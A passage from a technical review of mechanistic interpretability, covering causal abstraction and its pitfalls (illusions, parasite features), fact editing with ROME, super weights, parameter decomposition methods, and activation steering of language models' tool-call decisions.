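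The algorithm that stores the first object, however, stayed near 50% on the trained equality network with all three kinds of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible network, because further experiments suggested that the information was present in the states. A perfect map can exist but be too hard to learn, which gives researchers some protection against accepting every hypothesis. This protection is unreliable because it depends on the size of the map they train.

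### Illusions and dormant pathways

Rotations are much weaker than these flexible maps, but they can also make a network appear to use a state when it doesn't. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion. An intervention can produce the predicted output by activating a "dormant parallel pathway" that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs.

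Suppose a state has two numbers and later layers read only the first. In ordinary runs, the first is always 0, while the second is 1 for weather questions and −1 for everything else. The second number identifies weather questions perfectly but affects nothing, whereas the first would affect the output if it changed.

An investigator copies the state's component along the direction (1, 1) from a weather question into a request for a joke. The joke's state changes from (0, −1) to (1, 0). The output changes because the first number is no longer 0, and it changes in the expected way because the second number differed between the two inputs. The investigator seems to have found the state that represents weather, but the model never used this route.

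According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a state the model uses can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention that involves such directions need not be an illusion. In the two-number example, if ordinary weather questions instead gave (1, 1) and other requests gave (−1, −1), the model would use the diagonal direction, even though later layers would still read only the first number. Copying along the diagonal would then turn the joke's state into (1, 1), which is an ordinary state for a weather question.

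The reply is correct about ignored directions, but the original example still fails. The examples differ in whether the first number varies with the topic when nobody intervenes, which an investigator can check. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) similarly distinguishes between harmless and pernicious departures from a network's usual states. A departure along a direction that later layers ignore may do no harm, while one that activates a hidden pathway can mislead investigators about the network.

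### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue that this kind of mistake can occur without an ignored or dormant direction. In English, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the subject's number, not its gender. They asked whether an alignment search could still find a variable in a language model that makes the verb singular after "man" and plural after "woman".

In one thought experiment, an ordinary model gets an extra unit that records the subject's gender. The unit has no outgoing connections, so the model's outputs stay the same. But gender can still appear to control the verb if the test uses a direction halfway between the new unit and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Copying the state along that halfway direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man makes the model more likely to use "are".

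Real models have no such added unit, but they have many directions that could serve the same purpose. A parasite feature joins a discriminative direction, which separates inputs into two groups, to an unrelated steering direction, which changes the output when a state moves along it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can make this join if the groups are compact and far enough apart. The map turns differences along the discriminative direction into movement along the steering direction, multiplied by some factor $k$. It needs a factor that satisfies

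$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}} < k < \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}$$

The two groups are at least $2\delta_{\text{disc}}$ apart, and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference within a group. A movement of $\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}$ is enough to change any output, while a movement smaller than $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ changes none. Suppose the groups are 4 units apart with a spread of 0.5, and a movement of 3 changes any output while a movement of 1 changes none. Multiplying the distances by any factor between 0.75 and 2 then ensures that swaps between groups change the output and swaps within a group do not. The condition does not require the model itself to connect the two directions. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, covers rotations.

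The researchers then looked for the gender variable in a Pythia model with about a billion weights. Their maps rotated the whole state and then applied a linear transformation to only two of its coordinates, which makes them slightly more flexible than plain rotations. Swapping the supposed gender variable with these maps strongly affected whether the verb was singular or plural. Swaps made with plain rotations had a weaker effect.

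To see how the map produced this result, they moved states to many points across the two coordinates and recorded the outputs. Masculine and feminine subjects separated along one diagonal, and singular and plural verbs along the other. When they repeated the experiment with real agreement in number between subjects and verbs, the two directions were not perpendicular, and the model's ordinary states already lay in the regions that produced the right verbs.

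The hypothesis that an English verb agrees with gender is implausible, and the model's ordinary outputs would easily refute it. The researchers' other main example is more worrying because it concerns a plausible hypothesis from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. People who add 27 and 64 carry a 1 into the tens column, and a model might have a variable for this carry. If it does, copying in the variable's value from "18 plus 11", which needs no carrying, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

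Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answers more than 99% of such problems correctly, but rotations had failed to find a variable for carrying in it. The slightly more flexible maps found one. Again, one direction separated problems that need carrying from those that don't, and moving along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two coordinates from the state at that layer. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% on average. The fall was somewhat larger than the 0.13-point variation between random pairs, but far too small if the model needed the two coordinates to carry digits, since many of the problems would depend on them.

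This is good evidence that the model can add without these coordinates, though Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other components may have compensated. Their case is also less clear than the one about gender, because carrying affects the tens digit, and they have no general definition of what it means for two directions to be unrelated within a model. In a further experiment, they could join the same carrying direction to changes in the answer by amounts other than 10, which no correct method of addition would need. This makes the parasitic explanation more convincing, but the model may still have a real carrying variable elsewhere, perhaps in a form that linear maps cannot find.

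### Several algorithms and the wrong input

More than one algorithm may fit the same network, even without an artificial pathway. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, examines whether interpretability methods can identify a unique explanation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues report that the paper showed that many algorithms can align with one network.

Some of this variety is harmless because the descriptions differ only in detail. An equality network that perfectly matches the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$ must also match the less detailed algorithm that has only $B_1$ and does the rest in one step. The problem is more serious when the descriptions conflict about what happens inside the network, as they do for the circuit in which $D_1$ has no connection to the output.

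Even a simple program can pass the test when the stated algorithm names the wrong input as the cause. Suppose the program takes a city from the user's message, copies it into a variable called "place" and requests the weather there. It also receives the city in the user's account settings but ignores it. In every test, both cities are Tokyo or both are Oslo.

The hypothesis that the program copies the city from the account settings is false, but it predicts the right value for "place" and the right request in every test. Interventions do not expose the error either. If an investigator changes "place" to Oslo during a Tokyo run, the program requests the weather in Oslo, as the hypothesis also predicts. A user whose account is set to Oslo would expose the error by asking about Tokyo, because the program would request the weather in Tokyo while the hypothesis predicts a request for Oslo.

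With the added condition that the two cities are always the same, the hypothesis would make correct predictions but still name the wrong cause. The interventions did not help because they changed only what came after the inputs. To find out which input matters, an investigator must vary the inputs separately, including in combinations that rarely or never occur in ordinary use.

### Restricting the maps or asking for more than a match

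Researchers have kept causal abstraction despite these results. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as necessary for a valid interpretation but in need of further theory. Researchers disagree about what theory to add.

The simplest proposal is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. Many studies have found variables in language models this way, including variables for arithmetic, sentiment and facts. In the experiments on Pythia, the accuracy of linear maps rose as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible maps were almost perfectly accurate throughout training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. In some cases linear maps were more accurate than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

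A test limited to linear maps can also miss variables that a network stores. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can store it in "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction indicates a symbol and its size indicates the symbol's position. Linear maps cannot separate these cleanly. Geiger, Harding and Icard say there is no known example of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a nonlinear form, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Linear maps can also find false variables, as parasite features show.

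A more demanding test is whether a map generalises to inputs that differ systematically from its training data. In most of the experiments on random networks, the maps worked on ordinary held-out inputs, so those inputs did not show that anything was wrong with them. But when Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names, not a general way to find who was giving something to whom.

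A correct account of the algorithm a language model runs should still hold when details irrelevant to the algorithm change. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with children. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing the two pairs, the same method should work with arrows that point up or down. One study they cite tested language models on whether a price lies between two numbers. A later study varied details such as whether the price was in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, and found that variables located with linear maps helped to predict when models would still answer correctly.

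This is probably the most useful of the additional tests, because a false account can fail it in a way that matters to users. Other checks are still needed, because a parasite feature could generalise well if its two directions did, and gender and verb number exist in sentences of every kind. Useful checks include removing the supposed variable to see whether behaviour suffers, and running the same search on a network with random weights. If the search succeeds equally well on the random network, its success on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

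Geiger, Harding and Icard also suggest separating the question of whether a network implements an algorithm from the question of whether the algorithm explains the network's behaviour. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever any alignment map, however contrived, gives a perfect match. The theorem about arbitrary maps is not a problem for this minimal notion, because it guarantees that someone could in principle control the network through the algorithm's variables.

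The separation is reasonable, but it makes "implements" a much weaker claim than most readers would expect. In the circuit where $D_1$ has no connection to the output, controlling $B_1$ requires rewriting the rule for $D_2$, so the person who intervenes supplies part of the computation. An investigator who wants to know why a model sent an email needs to find the causal path the model used without such help. A match under an unrestricted map is close to worthless for that purpose, but a match can be strong evidence if the map is simple and the match still holds on new inputs and in removal experiments.

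Geiger, Harding and Icard add that people usually want an explanation to cover both a network's present behaviour and what it will do after further training changes its weights. Two networks can match the same algorithm now but respond differently to that training, and an experiment that only swaps internal states does not change the weights.

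## Experiments that change or take apart the weights

Changing a weight affects every later request, whereas overwriting an internal state affects only one run. Weights are also harder to match to a particular behaviour. Gemma 3 4B is a dense model, meaning that it uses almost all its weights for every token, so the weights it used for the Tokyo request are also used for a request for a joke.

Taking part is not the same as making a difference, however. Suppose a layer multiplies a state of two numbers by a matrix $W$, which is the sum of two simpler matrices:

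$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = A + B, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Weather questions produce the state (1, 1) and requests for jokes produce (1, −1). For a weather question, $A$ gives (2, 2) and $B$ gives (0, 0). For a joke request, $A$ gives (0, 0) and $B$ gives (4, −4). Subtracting $B$ from the weights would therefore ruin the jokes without changing the weather answers.

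In this layer, the pattern specific to jokes is spread over all four weights in $W$, and no single weight affects only jokes. For example, changing the top left weight from 3 to 0 alters the output for both kinds of request. To usefully tie a behaviour to weights, researchers have to find a change to the weights that affects this behaviour and leaves others alone.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

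In an influential early study, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the internal states behind factual answers, such as continuing "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They used causal tracing, a form of denoising that uses random noise instead of a comparison prompt. They saved the states from a clean run, then added noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" in a corrupted run, which usually stops the model from answering correctly. In a third, restored run, they kept the noise but copied back one saved state and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

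Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When the researchers repeated the restoration with the feed-forward blocks at that token held to their corrupted values, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, which suggests that they had acted through feed-forward blocks in higher layers.

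All of this is evidence about states. To test a claim about weights, Meng and colleagues treated the second matrix of a feed-forward block as a memory that returns a value vector when it receives a key vector. The key $k_*$ for the Space Needle is the block's intermediate state at the end of the name, averaged over texts with different random openings. They found the new value $v_*$ by searching for a block output that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "The Space Needle is a". They then replaced $W$ with

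$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ records how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

The added matrix has rank one, so it is a column of numbers times a row. It responds to one direction in the input and writes one direction to the output. If $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*$ has length 1, a key at right angles to $k_*$ keeps its old value, while a key with an overlap of 0.6 with $k_*$ gets 60% of the change. With the real $C$, the edit responds less to directions that are common among other keys, so it damages other facts less.

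In a test on 10,000 facts, the method, ROME, produced the desired answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model. Ordinary further training of a single layer reached 99.6%, so this score alone is weak evidence that the block works as a memory. On a harder set of false statements, there was better evidence: ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts without spreading to other subjects, a combination the older methods did not achieve.

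### Where tracing points and where edits work

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, it should help to choose which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, already knew. They traced each fact and used ROME to overwrite it at nine different layers, one at a time. Their main measure was how far an edit raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

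$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

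These percentages probably exaggerate the contrast. Average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held in tests with more variation, where Hase and colleagues tried several editing methods and several goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in an artificial task that copied its set-up, in which the edited model had to give the true answer despite noise in the subject's name. Even there, always editing the same early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

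Editing a layer that doesn't store a fact can still change the model's answer, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose a model is asked where the Space Needle is, and layer 5 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle" while no other layer contributes to either city's score. An edit that makes layer 15 add 6 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer, even though layer 15 held nothing about the Space Needle before. An edit at layer 3 could also work, by changing what layer 5 receives. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured something similar about the middle layers, but the newer work found that edits also succeeded well outside that range.

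The experiments show that a fact isn't necessarily stored where an edit changes the model's answer, and that the place where tracing gives the strongest result isn't necessarily the best place to edit. They don't refute the narrower claim that certain middle-layer states carried information about the fact and could restore the answer in a damaged run. Tracing and editing experiments answer different questions. An engineer who stops a model from sending unwanted emails by editing layer 20 has found a place to prevent the emails, but may still not know what caused them.

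Some later researchers have used ROME without tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applied it at the software's default layer. This is reasonable if the goal is to change an answer, but a successful edit made this way does not show where the old judgement came from.

### Weights that every behaviour needs

In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported that removing a single weight could ruin the text a large language model produces. They called such weights "super weights" and found them by looking for unusually large values in the model's internal states.

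*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the finding on ten models. The researchers confirmed that the reported weights were critical in the open models OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. But a weight's size was not enough to identify it as a super weight. In two models, removing the largest weights made no difference on any of three measures. The researchers conclude that the phenomenon depends on each model family's pattern of extreme activations.

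Removing a super weight can make a model fail even if that weight stores no knowledge of language or anything else. Suppose a state has three numbers, and one weight always sets the first to 10. The second is 1 for weather questions, and the third is 1 for jokes. Before the next layer, the model divides the state by its length, which is about 10, so the second number becomes roughly 0.1 for a weather question. Without the weight, the first number is 0, the length is 1 and the second number stays at 1. The next layer then receives a signal about ten times as large as it did in training. The same happens with jokes, so both kinds of answer may fail, although the weight holds no information about either topic.

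On Halpern and Pearl's definition, such a weight could count as an actual cause of the call to the weather tool, since the call would not have happened without it. The server's power supply could count as a cause too. Neither helps explain why the model called the weather tool instead of the search tool. To explain that, an investigator needs to find a part whose different values lead to different calls, and should check whether removing it harms the choice of tool more than other behaviours.

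### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find such parts across a whole network, without choosing a fact or a layer in advance. It rewrites the weights as a sum of components, as in $W = A + B$. The difficulty is that there are many ways to do this. The matrix from the start of this section is also the sum of its two columns:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

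Both sums are correct, and all four components have rank one. But a weather question uses both columns and only $A$ from the other pair. If weather questions produced (1, 0) and jokes produced (0, 1), the columns would be the better choice. The right decomposition therefore depends on the states the model passes through as well as its weights, as Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) say in *Weights Read and Write Features*.

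Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component $P_c$ is a complete set of values for all the network's weights, most of which may be zero. Training adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

$$L_{\text{faithful}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta,\ \sum_c P_c\Big)$$

$$L_{\text{minimal}} = D\big(f(x \mid \theta),\ f(x \mid \kappa(x))\big)$$

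$$L_{\text{simple}} = \sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The faithfulness loss makes the components add up to the original weights $\theta$. For the minimality loss, the method uses gradients to estimate which few components matter most for the input $x$ and adds them to give $\kappa(x)$. It then compares the output of this reduced network with the original output. The simplicity loss penalises active components that spread over many layers or need high-rank matrices. This penalty is based on the matrices' singular values $\lambda$, which measure how strongly each matrix acts in different directions.

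Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks for which they could say what the true parts should be. One network compresses five inputs into a state of two numbers and then reconstructs them. Its true parts are the five columns of its weight matrix, one for each input. Standard matrix methods such as singular value decomposition could find at most two parts. The new method found all five. Their directions had an average similarity of 0.998 out of 1 to the true ones, but they were about 11% too short. In a larger version with 40 inputs and ten numbers, the similarity was 0.996 and the parts were 6.5% too short.

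Another network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron has to help with several functions. The method found a component for each function. For most inputs, removing half of the components barely changed the output as long as the component for the function in use remained. The output changed much more when that component was among those removed. Some components also partly served another function, more often when the researchers divided the neurons between two layers.

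The method requires a lot of memory, because each component is as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduces the memory needed by using rank-one components that each belong to a single matrix. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 weights, but a rank-one component of it needs only a column and a row, or 1,536 numbers.

They also replaced the gradient estimates with an additional network that predicts the causal importance $g_c(x)$ of each component for each input. A component with an importance of 1 must stay fully on. One with an importance of 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the output. During training, the method multiplies each component by a random number in the allowed range:

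$$W'(x) = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c$$

Here $v_c$ is the direction the component reads, $u_c$ is the direction it writes, and $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The training objective rewards outputs that stay the same despite these reductions, and adds a penalty of $\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$ to push the importances towards zero. As before, the components must add up to the original weights.

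The method removes components in random combinations, so it cannot treat two components as unimportant just because each can back up the other. It recovered the expected parts in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones where the first method hardly worked.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted the stochastic method to GPT-2 small and applied it to two sentences, which said that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. In the first feed-forward block, Christensen and Smith found two components that were active only for parts of Bryant's name and one that was active only for "Woods". Suppressing these components in the original weights made the model much less likely to name the right sport, and each change mainly affected the athlete whose name activated the component. They suggest they may have found where the network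 stored the facts, far below the middle layers that tracing had pointed to.

Another explanation is that the components help the model recognise the name, and that later layers supply the sport. In support of their view, Christensen and Smith report that the edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. But that question does not contain the word "Woods", so a component that responds to that word would have little effect on the answer. Asking for an unrelated fact about Woods would be a better test, because a model that could no longer recognise the name would probably get that wrong too.

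### A language model in about 10,000 components

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest method in this line, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD makes the test of unimportant components much harder to pass by searching for the combination of reductions that does the most damage and training the components to withstand it.

They explain why the test needs to switch some of the unimportant components back on, using an example of a useless decomposition. It has a separate component for every text in the training data, chosen to give the right output for that text, and treats all the others as unimportant. This reproduces the model's behaviour on those texts but works as a lookup table, much like the unrestricted alignment maps that can match a network to any algorithm. It fails the test because the components that are switched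 back on interfere with the answer.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights that they had trained. The method used 9,972 components. On average, 205 of them (2.1%) were important for any one token. The number of components used hardly changed when the number available was varied from half to four times the original, whereas transcoders found more features whenever they were allowed more. This is some evidence that the number of components depends on the model and not just on a setting of the method.

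The claim that 205 components are enough needs a qualification. The table's last column shows when in its training the original model predicted text equally well.

| Version of the model | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
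| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

A model that runs only on the components marked as important is therefore noticeably worse than the original. In the adversarial test, after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant components, the output differed from the original by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means identical probabilities. After 320 steps the difference was 40.2, so some of these combinations matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues think requiring complete resistance to such searches would be too strict, since they can exploit tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they do not know how much resistance is enough.

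The components are more convincing in particular cases. Given `< u , v`, the model assigned a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket `>`. Removing the important components from the output of layer 2's attention lowered this to 0.02 and raised the probability of `)` from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still gave substantial probability to a closing bracket, but mostly to the wrong kind, so these components appear to carry information about which kind of bracket is needed.

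Layer 3 contains the opposite kind of component. Removing all the other important components from the layer's attention output lowered the probability of `>` only to 0.498, but removing this one practically destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think it mainly sets the typical size of internal states. Like the weight in the three-number example, it seems to be necessary but unrelated to brackets.

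Some components also span several of the units that researchers usually study. Researchers using VPD found a pair of components, spread over several attention heads, that directs attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution greatly reduced this attention in every head that had shown it clearly. One head in layer 1 attends mostly to the previous token, and an investigator might have attributed that behaviour to the head rather than to the pair.

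To test editing, Bushnaq and colleagues chose a component that responds to the first character of emoticons such as `:)`. They replaced the direction it writes with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a small add-on to the weights, trained on 947 examples, raised the probability of "o" with fewer side effects. They say they picked a favourable case. Because they kept the direction the component reads and replaced the one it writes, the edit is good evidence that the component detects emoticons but not evidence about what it originally wrote.

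### Cost and larger models

Decomposing even this small model required a lot of computation. Training the components took 400,000 steps and about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many tokens as were used to train the model. Each step also involved running the model several times to search for harmful combinations, and running once the network that predicts importance. That network's residual stream is more than twice as wide as the model's.

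Cao and colleagues tried to make decomposition practical for larger models. In their method, each component switches on with one feature of the internal states, like the features that sparse autoencoders find. The components learn to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, so the training signal does not have to pass back through all the later layers.

They compared this method with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. A language model judge was given five texts, four on which one component was active and one on which another was, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The last column compares removing selected components with removing random ones, by how well each confined its effects to one chosen feature.

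| Model | Method | Odd text found | Precision of edits, relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Cao and colleagues | 68% | 3.1 |
| | VPD | 37% | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Cao and colleagues | 62% | 2.7 |
| | VPD | 20% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Cao and colleagues | 57% | 6.7 |
| | VPD | 22% | 0.9 |

VPD's components scored no better than chance on interpretability in the two larger models, and were no better than random components for precise edits in any of the three. The developers of the rival method ran this comparison, and it covered only three matrices. VPD's scores on the larger models stayed close to chance even after the developers tried to help it by ignoring its weakest activations and adding their own local training signal.

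Cao and colleagues' new method leaves out VPD's training terms for removing components independently, because these had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. The resulting components are easier to read and edit, but the training doesn't ensure that the inactive ones can be safely removed in every combination. So a component could have a clear meaning and still depend on others that the method counts as inactive.

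They also decomposed all 72 main weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and looked for the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. One attention head in layer 8 normally helps later heads avoid the repeated name. Removing one pair of components from its weights strongly suppressed the attention pattern it uses to do this. Some components were broader than the circuit seemed to require. For example, one responded to any token that follows a name, although the task needs only the token that follows "John".

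Both groups suggest using decomposition to study how further training changes a model, though neither has tried it yet. An investigator could decompose only the difference between the old and new weights to trace a new behavior, such as calling a tool too often, to the weight changes that produced it.

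## Experiments on the states behind tool calls and robot movements

Much of the evidence so far comes from tasks with little at stake, such as completing a sentence about Mary and John. Researchers have also used probes, patching and steering on models that call tools and models that control robot arms. For tool calls, they have mostly studied the decision to call a tool separately from the choice of tool.

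### Whether to call a tool

Gong and colleagues used their pairs of coding requests to look for the state behind the special token that opens a tool call in Qwen3-8B. Each prompt offered a tool for writing files, and the two prompts in a pair used different verbs, such as "save" and "explore". They estimated the verb's effect from 300 pairs and kept another 200 for testing.

Researchers copied states from "save" prompts into the matching "explore" prompts, one layer and position at a time. In earlier layers, copying worked best at the verb. In later layers, it worked best at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its first token. At layer 24, copying only the state at the end of the prompt produced a tool call in every test pair.

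Gong and colleagues averaged the difference between the two states over the 300 pairs and called the result the tool-call vector. This is the steering vector that also worked on web searches, databases and email. Adding it at layer 24 in the "explore" prompts raised the special token's average logit to 32.50, about the level in the "save" prompts, and the model called the tool every time. Subtracting it in the "save" prompts stopped every call. The vector cannot be longer than the average natural difference between paired states, so this result does not depend on unusually large changes like those in Shih and colleagues' experiments.

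The researchers had kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision, which makes the perfect score less impressive. A harder test used long simulated conversations with telecom customers, in which the model had 16 to 43 tools available. Without any refitting, subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it caused a call at 70.0% of the points where the model would have replied in text. Random vectors of the same length changed 1.5% and 0% of these decisions, respectively. The vector also stopped 93.1% of calls on requests that contained no instruction, such as questions beginning "Is it true that".

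Results in six other models were similar but less consistent. In the conversations, adding the vector caused calls at 92% of text turns in Mistral Small 3.2 but only 7.5% in Qwen3.5-4B. In Qwen3.5-9B, subtracting a random vector 1.5 times as long as the tool-call vector stopped 73.8% of calls on the requests without instructions, so some of the tool-call vector's effect in that model may come from disturbing the state rather than from the vector's specific direction.

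A single vector's success does not mean that a single component controls the decision. In Qwen3-8B, copying the outputs of 18 components identified with ACDC from one prompt into the other fully restored the score for a call, but copying the outputs of random sets of the same size restored 98% of it. With another method, the researchers had to keep 100,000 connections to recover 81% of the difference between the prompts. Many contributions seem to have already combined by layer 24, so intervening there works well but shows little about where the decision began.

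### A default set by the prompt

Gong and colleagues argue that the prompt makes a tool call the default and that verbs such as "discuss" suppress it. In their account, this suppression has more effect than any signal to call the tool that "save" and "write" create.

Before the user's request, an agent's prompt contains instructions about its role, descriptions of the tools, and a template for formatting a call. The researchers removed these parts in turn and measured the average probability that Qwen3-8B would open a call. The neutral verbs included "consider" and "handle".

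| Prompt before the request | Neutral verb | Verb such as "discuss" |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85% | 0.4% |
| No format template | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% |
| No tool descriptions | 95% | 41% |
| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |

With only the template, the model almost always opened a tool call, even though the prompt described no tool and the user had asked for a discussion. Adding tool descriptions made the model sensitive to the verb in the user's request. Replacing the descriptions with irrelevant text of the same length preserved part of this sensitivity, so some of it comes from prompt length.

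However, whether calling is the "default" depends on the comparison. On a related set of tasks, the complete prompt led to a call 87% of the time with a neutral verb but only 32% of the time with no verb. Verbs such as "write" raised the rate to 100%, and verbs such as "discuss" lowered it to zero. Compared with having no verb, "write" raises the rate more than "discuss" lowers it.

The model's internal features give more direct evidence of suppression. The researchers used transcoders to split the feed-forward blocks of layers 20 to 23 into features. Features more active after verbs such as "discuss" contributed about twice as much to the difference between the prompts as features more active after verbs such as "write". One of the "discuss" features favours words such as "nowhere", "none" and "nothing". Removing the five strongest suppressing features, out of 655,360 features in those layers,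 raised the rate of calls on "discuss" prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%. Removing five other suppressing features chosen at random gave a rate of 2.5%.

Another experiment links these blocks to the tool-call vector. When the researchers replaced the blocks' outputs in "discuss" prompts with those from the paired "write" prompts, the model called the tool 95% of the time. They then restored the original state at layer 24 only along the vector's direction, and the calls fell to zero. When they instead restored everything except that direction, the rate was 99.5%. This is strong evidence that the blocks affect the call through this direction. The reverse swap lowered calls on "write" prompts only from 100% to 93%, so these four blocks matter more for preventing a call than for keeping one.

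Whether a verb leads to a tool call also depends on which tools the model has. "Review" led to a call in 4% of cases when the model had a tool for writing files, and in every case when it had one for submitting reviews. The tool-call vector therefore does not simply separate action words from discussion words.

### Which tool to call

Wu and colleagues studied how a model chooses between tools, using vectors like the one that redirected the Tokyo request. To make each vector, they averaged the model's internal states over two or three example requests for each of two tools, then subtracted one average from the other.

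Wu and colleagues tested this steering on all 210 ordered pairs of 15 invented tools, with requests they had not used to build the vectors. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion weights, the generated call named the intended tool in 56 to 78% of pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering. In the three models they examined most closely, random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most three of the 210 pairs.

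The experiment's design set an upper limit on these results. Wu and colleagues changed the state once, in the last layer, so they affected only the scores for the first token of the tool's name. Four of the tools have names that start with the same token, "get", so steering a weather request towards `get_news` only raises the score of a token that the model would have written anyway, and the model then continues with "weather".

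This rules out the 12 switches from one "get" tool to another. For each of the other 11 tools, a push towards "get" can lead to only one of the four "get" tools, which rules out another 33 switches. The remaining 165 are 79% of the total, so the best models came close to the maximum. The problem grows with the number of tools. In the three models tested, success fell from 63–75% with 15 tools to 20–25% with 150.

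On ToolBench, a collection of real software interfaces, the eight models reached the intended tool in only 23 to 37% of pairs. The 15 interfaces belonged to five domains, such as finance, and all the names within a domain began with the same token. A vector built only from the averages for each domain produced the same successes and failures in the three models tested. The original vector therefore seems to have selected the domain but not a particular tool within it.

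Steering also never switched a call between near-synonyms such as `send_email` and `send_message`. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the tools' average states being almost parallel, though changing the first token might have failed anyway because both names begin with "send". Steering worked better in another test, where the requests were all about a single topic. Among tools specific to airlines, it switched 52% of pairs in Gemma 3 4B and 44% in Qwen 3 4B, so the vectors can carry more than a broad topic.

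Steering can also change a tool call by directly raising the logit of the tool's name. A vector added in the last layer affects a token's logit only through its overlap with that token's output weights, as in direct logit attribution. Steering there could therefore change the call without affecting anything the model uses to select a tool.

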